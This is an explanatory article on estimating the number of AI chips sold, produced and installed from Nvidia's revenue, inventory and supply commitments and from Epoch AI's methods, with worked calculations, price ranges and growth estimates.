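# Estimating how many AI chips exist and are being built from company accounts and supply-chain data

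## How an AI chip passes through company accounts

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Nvidia sells the most and calls its chips GPUs. Google designs its own, called TPUs, and Amazon calls its main line Trainium. Nobody keeps a public register of how many AI chips exist, and most designers do not publish unit sales. Anyone who wants the number has to infer it from what companies tell shareholders about revenue, unsold goods, unpaid invoices and commitments to suppliers.

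The fullest public count comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the combined capacity of chips sold or delivered so far at more than 15 million Nvidia H100 equivalents. Epoch AI released that figure on January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, and analysts at banks such as HSBC and JP Morgan also make estimates, largely for paying clients, and Epoch AI draws on the part of their work that is public.

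Researchers want to know how many AI chips exist and are being built because computing capacity limits what AI companies can train and run. Governments want the same numbers for decisions such as export controls. When the United States began to allow case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in January 2026, the Institute for Progress (2026), a think tank, compared reported Chinese orders for more than two million H200s with Nvidia's reported stock of 700,000. Orders beyond that stock would require new production, and the institute estimated that each exported H200 displaces production of newer B200s with 1.7 times its processing performance.

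### From order to power-on

The table shows one Nvidia accelerator's path along what seems to be the usual route, where a server assembler buys the chip and resells it inside a finished machine.

| Stage | Owner of the hardware | Line in the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity reserved | None yet | Nvidia: purchase commitment, plus a prepayment if it pays a deposit |
| Logic die made | TSMC, then Nvidia | TSMC: revenue at handover. Nvidia: inventory (work in process) |
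| Memory bought and attached | Nvidia | Nvidia: inventory (raw materials, then work in process, then finished goods) |
| Board and rack assembled | Server assembler | Nvidia: revenue and a receivable. Assembler: inventory |
| Rack delivered | Cloud company | Assembler: revenue and a receivable. Buyer: capital spending and property |
| Rack powered on | Cloud company | Buyer: depreciation begins |

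Nvidia has other companies make its chips. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names TSMC and Samsung as the makers of its wafers, SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as the sellers of its memory, and Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet among the firms that assemble and test its products. These suppliers need notice, and in periods of growth Nvidia may place orders it cannot cancel, pay premiums, or put down deposits to secure capacity, according to *Business*, a chapter of the same filing.

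A purchase commitment is a promise to pay for goods or capacity that a company has not yet received. Since nothing has changed hands, the commitment stays off the balance sheet, and Nvidia lists it in the notes to its accounts. Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) lists $279 billion of supply and capacity commitments as of July 26, 2026, compared with $31.6 billion of inventory on the balance sheet. A deposit does appear on the balance sheet, because cash has left the company. Nvidia records it as a prepayment, an asset that represents goods it has yet to receive. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), interim chief executive Colette Kress indicated on the latest earnings call that Nvidia could advance money to suppliers to speed up their expansion.

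TSMC then makes the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, on a wafer that yields dozens of them. At handover TSMC books revenue and the die enters Nvidia's inventory, the goods a company owns but has not sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components explains how the three classes of inventory map onto the factory floor:

- Raw materials are parts that Nvidia has received but not yet used. For data-center GPUs, Epoch AI assumes that these are mostly high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the die.
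- Work in process runs from the bare die through CoWoS, the TSMC packaging process that joins dies and memory into one accelerator, and on through final assembly and testing.
- Finished goods are complete accelerators awaiting sale.

A die can become Nvidia's property without leaving TSMC's premises, because TSMC also does the packaging. Nvidia's raw-materials line doesn't cover everything waiting to go into its chips, because its suppliers buy most of the raw materials themselves.

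To be used, an accelerator has to go onto a board and into a server. In Nvidia's best-selling current format, it then goes into a rack that holds 72 accelerators. Nvidia sells some complete systems, but other firms appear to assemble most of the servers that contain its chips, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data. Nvidia books revenue when it delivers to its direct customer, which may be a server maker, a distributor, a cloud company or an AI developer. When an assembler buys the chips, Nvidia therefore books the sale before the rack is built.

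The amount a customer owes is a receivable until the customer pays. Nvidia generally expects payment shortly after delivery, though it gives some investment-grade buyers with large data-center projects between 90 days and a year to pay. Customers can also pay in advance, and these advances are a liability for Nvidia until the goods ship. They stood at $2.8 billion in July 2026, up from $160 million in January.

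From this point, Nvidia's accounts don't show where the chip is. It is in the assembler's inventory, unless the final customer already owns it and has supplied it to the assembler on consignment. When the assembler delivers the rack, it books revenue for the whole machine, including the chips, so adding Nvidia's revenue to the assembler's would count the same chips twice. The buyer records the rack as property and equipment, and the payment as capital spending.

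No company records a sale when the buyer switches the rack on. The only change in the accounts is that the buyer starts to depreciate the equipment. The gap between delivery and operation can last weeks or months, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership. Nvidia claims that its largest cloud customers brought systems with its newest platform, Vera Rubin, into production in about one month, which Tom's Hardware reports is twice as fast as with the previous platform.

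Epoch AI regards the inventory on Google's and Amazon's own balance sheets as uninformative because outside partners help manufacture both companies' chips. Google, for example, buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which places the orders with TSMC.

### Produced, delivered, installed

AI chips can be counted in at least three ways, because a finished chip may not have been sold yet, or may have been sold but sit idle. Chips produced means all the chips that have come out of the factories. Delivered stock means the chips that makers have sold or handed over to date, minus any that owners have since retired. Installed stock means the chips that are in a data center, have power and are ready for use.

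Epoch AI's headline totals count delivered chips. They are based mainly on vendors' revenue, so they include chips still at an assembler and exclude unsold goods in Nvidia's inventory. The 700,000 H200s in the export debate, for example, were produced but not delivered. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips, on the reasoning that sales have grown so fast that old chips make up little of the total. That seems fair for now, but the reasoning would be weaker if growth slowed.

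A simple identity connects production to sales:

production = sales + change in inventory

The change in stock is the closing stock minus the opening stock. A hypothetical designer that opens a quarter with 200,000 finished chips, sells 900,000 and closes with 350,000 must have made 900,000 + 150,000 = 1,050,000. If it sells 1,200,000 in the next quarter and closes with 250,000, it made 1,200,000 − 100,000 = 1,100,000. Sales rose by a third but production rose by less than 5%, so someone who looked only at revenue would have greatly overestimated the growth in production.

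The same invented firm can also illustrate the gap between chips delivered and chips installed. Suppose that, of the 900,000 chips it sold in the first quarter, 250,000 are still with assemblers at the end of the quarter and another 150,000 are in racks waiting for power. Three counts for that quarter are then correct: 1,050,000 chips produced, 900,000 delivered and 500,000 installed.

The sum is harder to do with real accounts because they give inventory in dollars, valued at what the goods cost to make, while they record revenue at what customers pay. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia had $24.1 billion in cost of revenue and $72.1 billion in gross profit, so its revenue was $96.2 billion, about four times its cost of revenue.

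The gap can be wider for a single chip. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs around $6,400 to make, from a bill of materials (an itemised estimate of the cost of the parts and processing). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2024 that the chip would sell for between $30,000 and $40,000. At a cost of $6,400 each, $6.4 billion of finished B200s in inventory would be about a million chips, while $6.4 billion of B200 revenue, at $35,000 each, would be about 183,000.

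Dollar balances can also change without any chip being made or sold. In April 2025, Washington imposed a licence requirement on the H20, a weaker Nvidia GPU for the Chinese market, and Nvidia then took a $4.5 billion charge for excess inventory and purchase obligations. Writing down unsold chips lowers the inventory balance even though the chips are still in the warehouse. The identity therefore needs corrections for changes like this when it is applied in dollars, though it holds exactly in units.

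### Different chips, uncertain inputs

A plain count gives a weak chip the same weight as a strong one. Epoch AI gets round this with the H100-equivalent, or H100e:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

The peak is for dense operations, so it excludes any speedup from skipping zeros. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI uses 8-bit figures because it understands that 8-bit formats are now widely used, both for running models and for training at the major laboratories. It uses 16-bit figures for chips that do not support 8-bit arithmetic. It thinks the choice of format seldom matters, since halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's peak speed.

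The 15 million H100e in the January 2026 release is thus a measure of computing power, not a count of physical chips. It is based on chip specifications, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy because real performance can differ from them. For example, the H200 differs from the H100 mainly in having 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, which changes how well it runs large models but barely affects a measure of peak arithmetic.

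Most inputs to these estimates are ranges. Suppose Nvidia earned between $27 billion and $33 billion from one type of GPU in a quarter, at an average price between $33,000 and $42,000. Epoch AI uses this price range for the GB200, a version of the B200 sold with an Nvidia processor. Dividing the lowest revenue by the highest price gives 643,000 chips, and dividing the highest revenue by the lowest price gives 1 million. Both extremes are improbable because each requires revenue and price to be at opposite ends of their ranges at the same time.

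A Monte Carlo estimate accounts for uncertainty in revenue and price by drawing a value for each at random from its range and dividing revenue by price to get a number of chips. A program repeats this thousands of times. The median result is the headline figure, and the 5th and 95th percentiles bound a 90% interval. Epoch AI uses 10,000 draws for its component estimates, according to its *FAQ* on that dataset. For most intervals in its sales data, the upper end is about twice the lower end.

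Such an interval is only as reliable as the ranges used to calculate it. Epoch AI describes its GB200 price range as "a somewhat unprincipled widening" of a narrower one from $35,000 to $40,000, and if the true price lay outside the wider range, more draws would not correct the estimate. Even when two companies' intervals overlap, it may be clear which company holds more Nvidia chips. Both holdings may be uncertain because the total number of Nvidia chips is uncertain. Epoch AI points out that a higher total would then tend to raise both holdings, so the larger holder could well remain the larger.

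### Nvidia's calendar

Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January and is numbered by the year in which it ends. Fiscal 2027 runs from late January 2026 to January 31, 2027, so it covers most of calendar 2026. Its first three quarters closed on April 26, July 26 and October 25, 2026.

To compare Nvidia with companies on other fiscal calendars, Epoch AI spreads each fiscal quarter's revenue evenly over its days, then adds up the days in each calendar quarter. For example, July to September 2026 includes 26 of the 91 days in Nvidia's second fiscal quarter and 66 of the 91 days in its third. Total revenue in those fiscal quarters is $96.2 billion and $115.8 billion, so revenue for the calendar quarter is 27.5 + 84.0 = $111.5 billion. The method assumes constant sales within each fiscal quarter, which is slightly wrong for a company growing this fast.

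Nvidia's fiscal 2027 also has 53 weeks, and the extra week makes the fourth quarter 14 weeks long instead of the usual 13. Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for that quarter, 12% more than in the third. Revenue per week would rise only about 4%, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion.

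## Nvidia's revenue: turning sales into a count of GPUs

Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but rarely says how many GPUs it has sold. Epoch AI estimates the number by dividing revenue by price, one type of GPU at a time:

GPUs sold = data-center compute revenue × share from hardware × share from that GPU ÷ average selling price

The average selling price is what Nvidia earns from a type of GPU divided by the number it sells. Total revenue comes from Nvidia's accounts, and its split between types of GPU comes mostly from remarks on earnings calls. Nvidia doesn't publish average prices, so Epoch AI works them out from press reports and analysts' estimates. Even so, Epoch AI is more confident in its Nvidia figures than in those for any other chip designer.

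### Revenue from AI hardware

Until early 2026, Nvidia divided its data-center revenue into compute and networking. Compute covered GPUs, other processors and the servers around them. Networking covered the cables and switches that connect chips. Epoch AI mostly leaves networking revenue out when it estimates the number of GPUs.

| Nvidia fiscal period | Data-center revenue | Compute revenue | Compute share |
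|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (Feb 2022 to Jan 2023) | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion | 75% |
| 2024 (Feb 2023 to Jan 2024) | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion | 82% |
| 2025 (Feb 2024 to Jan 2025) | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion | 89% |
| 2026, first three quarters (Feb to Oct 2025) | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion | 84% |

The 75% in the first row is an assumption, because Epoch AI had no explicit networking figure for 2022.

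Compute revenue also includes software and a cloud service, which brought in about $2 billion of the roughly $100 billion total in 2024. Epoch AI therefore assumes that 95% to 99% of compute revenue comes from hardware. The cloud service reportedly runs mostly on capacity rented from companies that bought Nvidia's GPUs, so Nvidia seems to keep few chips that a count of sales would miss.

### Splitting revenue between generations

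Nvidia doesn't consistently publish revenue by chip, but executives often say how far one generation has replaced another. The Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, made up about 80% of the relevant revenue in 2023 and 2024. Its successor, Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300, brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025, about a third of data-center revenue. In the next quarter, it made up nearly 70% of data-center compute revenue. Versions that Nvidia weakened to meet US export rules for China, such as the H20, accounted for around 15% of sales while their export was legal.

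These remarks can mislead. In spring 2025 Nvidia said the transition to Blackwell was "nearly complete", but sales of the H100 and H200 rose the following quarter.

Mistakes in the split matter because prices differ so much. A billion dollars buys about 83,000 H20s at $12,000 each, but only about 23,000 GB300s, the upgraded version of the GB200, at $43,000 each. Assigning $1 billion to the wrong one of these two would therefore change the count by about 60,000 chips.

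### What Nvidia charges

Epoch AI uses these ranges for the revenue that Nvidia receives per GPU:

| GPU | Sales period | Price range |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2022 to 2023 | $10,000 to $15,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2022 to 2023 | $27,000 to $35,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2024 | $25,000 to $32,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000 to $30,000 |
| H20 | 2024 | $10,000 to $15,000 |
| H20 | 2025 | $10,000 to $13,000 |
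| GB200 | From late 2024 | $33,000 to $42,000 |
| GB300 | From mid-2025 | $38,000 to $49,000 |

The price evidence is best for Hopper. In late 2025 Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had earned $100 billion from 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China, or $25,000 each. Both numbers look rounded. SemiAnalysis had put the H100 at between $20,000 and $23,000 in September 2024, after a price cut. Epoch AI's ranges for 2024 and 2025 are somewhat higher, partly because the H200 costs more than the H100. The H200's extra memory, at $10 to $20 a gigabyte, adds about $1,000 to the cost of making it. Nvidia charges about four times what its products cost to make, a gross margin of about 75%, so the memory would add about $4,000 to the price.

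The best-documented Blackwell price is for the NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB200 rack sells for $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU. HSBC estimates $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. Epoch AI sets its range towards the lower end of these figures because Nvidia books some of the rack price as networking revenue, and some goes to other companies that supply parts or assemble the rack.

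Estimating the price from the chip's production cost gives a lower figure. At a gross margin of 75% to 80%, a B200 that costs $6,400 to make would sell for about $26,000 to $32,000. Epoch AI gives this estimate less weight because it doesn't know Nvidia's margin on the B200 specifically.

The GB300 price range is the GB200 range plus 10% to 20%. Most of the difference seems to come from memory. The B300 has about 100 gigabytes more than the B200, which at $15 a gigabyte and a 75% margin would raise the price by about $6,000. Apple reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million for each GB300 rack, or $51,000 to $55,000 per GPU. The largest buyers tend to pay less, and Apple isn't one of them.

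### Chips sold inside servers

When Nvidia sells a complete server, its compute revenue includes payment for the casing, power supplies and other parts as well as the GPUs. Dividing that revenue by the price of a bare GPU would therefore overcount the GPUs. By one estimate, an H100 server with eight GPUs sells for 38% more than the GPUs alone.

The effect on the count is smaller than 38%, because other companies assemble most of the servers. According to a 2023 estimate, servers packaged by Nvidia made up 20% of its data-center revenue. If the other parts make up 28% of such a server's price (0.38 ÷ 1.38), they account for less than 6% of data-center revenue. Some of that is networking, which the model has already removed. Epoch AI uses price ranges wide enough to cover the uncertainty instead of modeling the server business separately.

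### One quarter worked through

In the quarter to October 2025, for example, Nvidia's compute revenue was $43.03 billion and its networking revenue was $8.19 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. BitcoinMiningStock's summary of that quarter's call, *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*, puts Hopper revenue at about $2 billion and the GB300's share of Blackwell revenue at two-thirds.

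1. Take 97% of compute revenue as hardware: $41.7 billion.
2. Subtract $2 billion for Hopper, which leaves $39.7 billion for Blackwell.
3. Split Blackwell into $26.5 billion of GB300s and $13.2 billion of GB200s.
4. Divide by prices near the middle of Epoch AI's ranges: $43,000 for a GB300, $37,000 for a GB200 and about $26,000 for a Hopper.

The result is about 616,000 GB300s, 357,000 GB200s and 77,000 Hoppers, or 1.05 million GPUs in total. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia sold 940,000 B300s from launch to October 2025, so about 600,000 for the latest quarter is plausible.

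Dividing revenue by price can also give an upper limit on the number of chips sold. Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) reports that H200 sales to customers based in China made up less than 1% of the $89 billion in data-center revenue for the quarter to July 2026. At $22,000 each, the low end of Epoch AI's latest price range for Hopper chips, those sales amount to at most about 40,000 chips, a small fraction of the two million that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered.

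Epoch AI calculates its published figures from Monte Carlo draws rather than from single values like these. Its *AI chip production* gives a median of 791,000 H100s and H200s for July to September 2024, with a 90% interval from 676,000 to 930,000. The upper end of that interval is 1.4 times the lower end, compared with 2.3 times for Google's TPU v5p in the same months.

### The check against Nvidia's own totals

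Huang's disclosure allows a direct test. He gave cumulative shipments to October 2025, excluding China, and Epoch AI compared them with its model.

| Generation | Nvidia's disclosure | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 million | 4.3 million | 7.5% too high |
| Blackwell | 3 million | 2.54 million | 15% too low |
| Both | 7 million | 6.84 million | 2% too low |

Nvidia's slide showed 6 million Blackwell GPUs. Each Blackwell package contains two dies, and Nvidia counted each die as a GPU. Counting each package as one GPU, as is usual, gives 3 million.

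The total is much closer than either generation on its own because the two errors partly offset each other. However, the Hopper result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model isn't fully independent of Huang's figures. Epoch AI had already raised its assumed Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025, partly in response to those figures.

There is also a puzzle in the Hopper revenue. Epoch AI's split assigns about $126 billion to Hopper, not $100 billion. At $25,000 each, $126 billion would mean 5 million GPUs, which Huang would hardly have rounded down to 4 million. At $30,000 each it would mean 4.2 million, which fits. Alternatively, some of the $126 billion may have come from something else. Epoch AI suggests:

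- server equipment that Nvidia sold with the GPUs
- the L40, a lesser data-center GPU whose sales the model treats as zero
- A100s and Blackwells, if the model gives them too little of the revenue
- software and other extras, if they bring in more than the model assumes

The L40 probably explains little. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023, and Epoch AI finds it hard to believe sales came close to $20 billion.

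Rounding can't explain the Blackwell shortfall either. The model's 2.54 million GPUs contain about 5 million dies, and a chief executive presenting sales figures would be more likely to round that down than up to 6 million. The model may assign some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, but this would explain less than half of the 460,000-GPU gap. The 300,000 surplus Hoppers, at about $28,000 each, represent only $8.5 billion, enough for roughly 215,000 more Blackwells.

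Prices could account for the rest. Epoch AI's Blackwell counts, multiplied by prices in the middle of its ranges, imply revenue of about $100 billion and an average price of about $39,400. If the extra $8.5 billion is added to that revenue, 3 million GPUs would have sold for an average of about $36,200, only 8% less. Epoch AI's prices may be too high because it treats every Blackwell as a GB200 or GB300, although Nvidia also sells cheaper standalone versions, and because the GB300's share of sales may be lower than the model assumes.

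The error in computing power is larger than the 2% error in the total number of chips. A Blackwell does more operations per second than a Hopper, so the missing Blackwells outweigh the surplus Hoppers when Epoch AI converts them to H100 equivalents. If many of the missing chips are weaker Blackwell versions, the error in computing power will be smaller.

Huang's totals exclude the chips for China, but Reuters reported that analysts put 2024 shipments of one of them, the H20, at about 1 million. Epoch AI's four quarterly estimates add up to 963,000. Here too, the estimates agree partly because they use similar prices. The analysts' figures imply a price of about $12,000, close to the middle of Epoch AI's range.

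### Nvidia's new revenue categories

In the first quarter of fiscal 2027, Nvidia began dividing data-center revenue by type of customer in its quarterly revenue table. "Hyperscale" covers public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and the other category covers AI clouds, industrial companies and enterprises. The table has no rows for compute or networking, and Nvidia has recast the earlier quarters in the same way. On the August 2026 call, Nvidia said networking had grown 18% over the previous quarter but gave no dollar figure.

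The data-center total is still comparable with the old series. For the quarter to October 2025, the recast table gives $51.2 billion, the same as the old compute and networking figures added together. But the table no longer gives the compute share, which is the model's first input.

"Compute & Networking", one of Nvidia's two reporting segments, combines both businesses, so its revenue can't be used as a figure for compute alone. It also doesn't exactly match data-center revenue. In the quarter to October 2026, the segment's revenue was $106 billion, according to Tom's Hardware, while data-center revenue was $107.6 billion.

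An analyst can assume that compute still makes up 84% of data-center revenue, its last known share, from the quarter to October 2025. Applying 84% to $107.6 billion gives $90.4 billion of compute revenue a year later. The true share could well be lower, because networking revenue had been growing much faster than compute revenue, by 162% in a year compared with 56%. Each five percentage points of error in the share changes the estimate by $5.4 billion, or about 125,000 GB300s. In the quarter to July 2026, however, networking revenue and total data-center revenue both grew 18%, so the share held steady in that quarter.

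Compute revenue is also becoming a less reliable guide to the number of GPUs, because more of it comes from other products. Sales of Nvidia's Grace processor exceeded $5 billion over the 12 months to July 2026, and Nvidia now sells its successor, Vera, on its own as well as alongside GPUs. It reports demand for about $20 billion of server processors and expects revenue from them to more than double in fiscal 2028. Nvidia has also begun selling racks of chips that use technology from Groq, an AI chip company. Counting $1 billion of revenue from these products as GPU revenue overstates the number of GPUs by about 23,000 GB300s.

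The new categories may still help in estimating prices, because large cloud companies and smaller ones pay different amounts for the same rack. In the quarter to October 2026, hyperscale revenue was 71% higher than a year earlier, while revenue from other data-center customers was 195% higher. If these other customers pay more per GPU, the average price has risen, and a model that uses the old average will overestimate the number of chips.

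### Counting Vera Rubin GPUs

Revenue for a whole platform can be used instead of the missing compute figure. Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter to October 25, 2026, although production shipments had begun only in August. Its main version, like Blackwell's, is a rack of 72 GPUs, so converting this revenue into a GPU count requires a price per rack.

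Reported prices range from $5 million to $7 million per rack, but they are not firmly confirmed. At $7 million, $20 billion buys about 2,860 racks, or 206,000 GPUs. At $5 million, it buys 4,000 racks, or 288,000 GPUs. Since revenue was slightly below $20 billion, both estimates are slightly too high.

Two statements by Nvidia on the August call provide a rough test of the price. Nvidia put its revenue opportunity from Vera Rubin at $40 billion for each gigawatt of data-center capacity. It also said that a planned 4.25-gigawatt site in Ohio could hold about 1.5 million of its GPUs. Together these imply:

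$40 billion × 4.25 ÷ 1.5 million = about $113,000 per GPU, or $8.2 million for every 72

This figure is higher than the price of a rack because the $40 billion also covers networking between racks, additional processors and Groq hardware. A rack at $5 million to $7 million would account for 61% to 86% of the figure. The reported price range is therefore compatible with Nvidia's statements, though they don't confirm it, and Nvidia may not have measured power the same way in both. If the nearly $20 billion included these extras in the same proportions, the quarter's sales would amount to about 176,000 GPUs.

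Networking could make the estimate too high or too low. If the $20 billion of platform revenue includes switches and cables outside the racks, customers spent less than that on racks and bought fewer GPUs than estimated. If the $20 billion excludes networking, dividing it by the rack price gives too few GPUs, because that price includes the networking inside the rack.

Accounting for partners' margins raises the estimated count. When an assembler sells the rack, the buyer's price includes the assembler's profit and parts from other suppliers, which Nvidia doesn't receive as revenue. Nvidia's revenue per rack is lower than the rack price, so $20 billion of revenue represents more racks than it would at the full rack price. The percentages in this table are illustrative.

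| Assumption | Nvidia revenue from racks | Nvidia revenue per rack | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | $20 billion | $5 million to $7 million | 206,000 to 288,000 |
| 15% of revenue is networking outside the racks | $17 billion | $5 million to $7 million | 175,000 to 245,000 |
| Partners and other suppliers receive 10% of the rack price | $20 billion | $4.5 million to $6.3 million | 229,000 to 320,000 |
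| Both | $17 billion | $4.5 million to $6.3 million | 194,000 to 272,000 |

All these figures count packages, not dies, and leave out GPUs that Nvidia has made but not yet sold.

Prices from this first quarter may soon be out of date. Nvidia has been absorbing higher memory costs to honour existing orders, but it plans to charge more from the start of fiscal 2028. It expects revenue to grow by about 75% that year but hasn't disclosed how much it will raise prices. If the average price rose by 10%, then 75% more revenue would mean only 59% more GPUs (1.75 ÷ 1.10 = 1.59).

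### The worldwide total and its growth

Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing power in Epoch AI's data, and Google and Amazon make up much of the rest. Errors in the prices used for Nvidia's chips therefore affect the estimated worldwide total. If Nvidia's share is 60% and its true prices are 10% higher than those in the model, correcting them lowers its chip count by 9% and the world total by about 5%.

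The January 2026 total of more than 15 million H100 equivalents is out of date. Later documentation by Epoch AI gives about 20 million, including more than 10 million sold in 2025. Neither figure includes the large volumes sold since.

For growth, the latest figure comes from October 29, 2026. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A growth factor converts to a doubling time as follows:

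doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln(annual growth factor)

Growth of 2.5 times a year means doubling every 9.1 months. Growth was much faster in 2023, at roughly 6 times a year, when Nvidia's H100 sales rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recognised no revenue from its Rubin chips by July 2026, the end of the last quarter in Epoch AI's data.

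In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that total AI computing capacity had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. The 90% interval was 2.7 to 4.1 a year, or a doubling time of six to eight months, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data. The newer figure of 2.5 a year is below that interval, but it measures growth in quarterly sales from 2024, whereas the older one measures growth in total capacity and includes the surge of 2023.

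Total capacity can grow faster than sales for some time after sales growth slows. Suppose makers sell 1 unit of computing power in the first year, 6 in the second and 15 in the third. Sales in the third year are 2.5 times those in the second, but the total rises from 7 to 22, or 3.1 times. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports a smaller gap for 2025, when the world's stock tripled and newly installed computing power was 2.7 times that of 2024. By November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that compute capacity was growing 2.6 times a year.

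If sales continued to grow 2.5 times a year from 10 million H100 equivalents in 2025, makers would have sold roughly 16 million more in the first nine months of 2026, bringing the total to about 36 million by the end of September. Epoch AI's growth rate doesn't yet reflect the new Rubin platform, so this rough projection would be too low if Rubin's first sales lifted growth above that rate.

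## Nvidia's inventory: counting chips made but not yet sold

A count based on Nvidia's revenue leaves out chips that Nvidia has made but not yet sold, which appear in its inventory. On January 25, 2026, Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of work in process and $8.8 billion of finished goods, or $21.4 billion in all.

Epoch AI uses these balances to estimate what Nvidia produced in late 2025. Many of the chips that Nvidia sold in early 2026 had already used silicon, memory and packaging capacity before the end of 2025. Sales figures for early 2026 weren't available when Epoch AI built its model, so it used the January inventory instead. This makes the estimate slightly high, because Nvidia's balance date falls nearly four weeks after the end of the calendar year.

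### From dollars to chips

Nvidia's inventory covers several lines of business, so Epoch AI assumes that data-center GPUs make up 70% to 80% of each balance, which is roughly their share of Nvidia's revenue. It then divides that amount by the bill of materials per GPU, since inventory is recorded at cost.

Take the finished goods, with a GPU share of 75%, and suppose that every chip is a B200 costing about $6,400:

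$8.8 billion × 0.75 ÷ $6,400 = about 1.03 million chips

Dividing the same $6.6 billion by a selling price of $38,000 gives about 174,000 chips, too low by a factor of six.

The GPU share matters less. At 70% the estimate is 960,000 chips, and at 80% it is 1.1 million. But the true share could lie outside that range, because a product's share of revenue can differ from its share of costs. Suppose GPUs bring in 75% of revenue at a gross margin of 78%, and everything else earns 65%. GPUs then account for only about 65% of costs. Their share of inventory could also be higher than their share of revenue, since a company tends to build up stock of its fastest-growing products. Epoch AI allows for this at AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in GPUs. AMD's Instinct GPUs brought in about 21% of its revenue in 2025, but Epoch AI assigns them 40% of AMD's inventory, with a range from 15% to 70%.

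The cost per chip may be a larger source of error. The bill of materials covers the packaged chip and a small allowance for other parts, but many Blackwells leave Nvidia on boards that also carry an Nvidia CPU. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Results* gives revenue of $57.0 billion and a gross margin of 73.4% for the quarter to October 2025, so the cost of revenue was about $15.2 billion. If three-quarters of that went on compute products, and Nvidia sold 1.05 million GPUs that quarter, as estimated from its revenue, each GPU cost about $10,800.

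Some of the $10,800, such as charges for excess stock, is never counted in inventory as part of a chip's cost. But if finished GPUs were recorded at that cost, $6.6 billion would represent about 610,000 of them. The 1.03 million is therefore better read as a high estimate for a stock made up entirely of B200s.

### What the finished goods contained

Reuters reported that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. Epoch AI values them at $3,480 each, deducts the $2.45 billion total from Nvidia's finished goods, and assigns 75% of the remainder to the B300 and 25% to the B200.

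The B300's extra 96 gigabytes of memory, at $15 a gigabyte, would raise its cost to about $7,800. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Subtract the H200s: $8.8 billion − $2.45 billion = $6.35 billion.
2. Take 75% as data-center GPUs: $4.76 billion.
3. Divide $3.57 billion by $7,800, which gives about 458,000 B300s.
4. Divide $1.19 billion by $6,400, which gives about 186,000 B200s.

That makes about 640,000 Blackwells and, with the H200s, 1.34 million finished chips. The order of the steps matters because H200s are also data-center GPUs. Taking the GPU share before subtracting the H200s leaves about 560,000 Blackwells. Assuming instead that everything left after the subtraction is GPUs gives about 860,000. Epoch AI's methodology has no count of unsold Blackwells to compare with these figures, because it is meant to estimate how much silicon, memory and packaging the chips consumed.

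The H200s make up more than half of the chips in this estimate but only 28% of the dollars. An analyst who didn't know about these older chips would have converted the same balance entirely into Blackwells and counted about 890,000 of them, nearly 40% too many.

### Half-built chips and stored memory

Work in process is harder to convert into a number of chips, because a bare die costs far less than a finished accelerator. In Epoch AI's model, testing and cutting the wafer takes one to four weeks, and packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight more. Chips have no memory attached until packaging.

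Nvidia doesn't disclose what share of chips have reached packaging. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI assumed half. The newer methodology assumes 70%, with a range from 55% to 82%, based on the time a chip spends at each stage. The timings imply a share between 67% (eight weeks out of twelve) and 89% (eight out of nine), so 70% is towards the low end. There is some reason to choose a low figure, because when production is growing, more chips enter the process than leave it, and the early stages hold more than their usual share.

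We can illustrate the assumption's effect using 75% of the balance, or $6.6 billion, and Epoch AI's mix of 80% B300s and 20% B200s. With that mix, a packaged chip costs about $7,500. Epoch AI estimates that logic accounted for 13% of the leading designers' spending on AI chip components in 2025, so a die without memory might cost about $900.

| Share that has reached packaging | Average cost per chip | Chips in process | Chips with memory attached |
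|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $4,200 | 1.57 million | 780,000 |
| 70% | $5,500 | 1.19 million | 840,000 |

Raising the assumed share of packaged chips from 50% to 70% lowers the estimated total by almost a quarter, because these more expensive chips then account for more of the same $6.6 billion. The number of chips with memory rises by only about 7%. The choice of share therefore affects an estimate of logic dies much more than an estimate of memory use.

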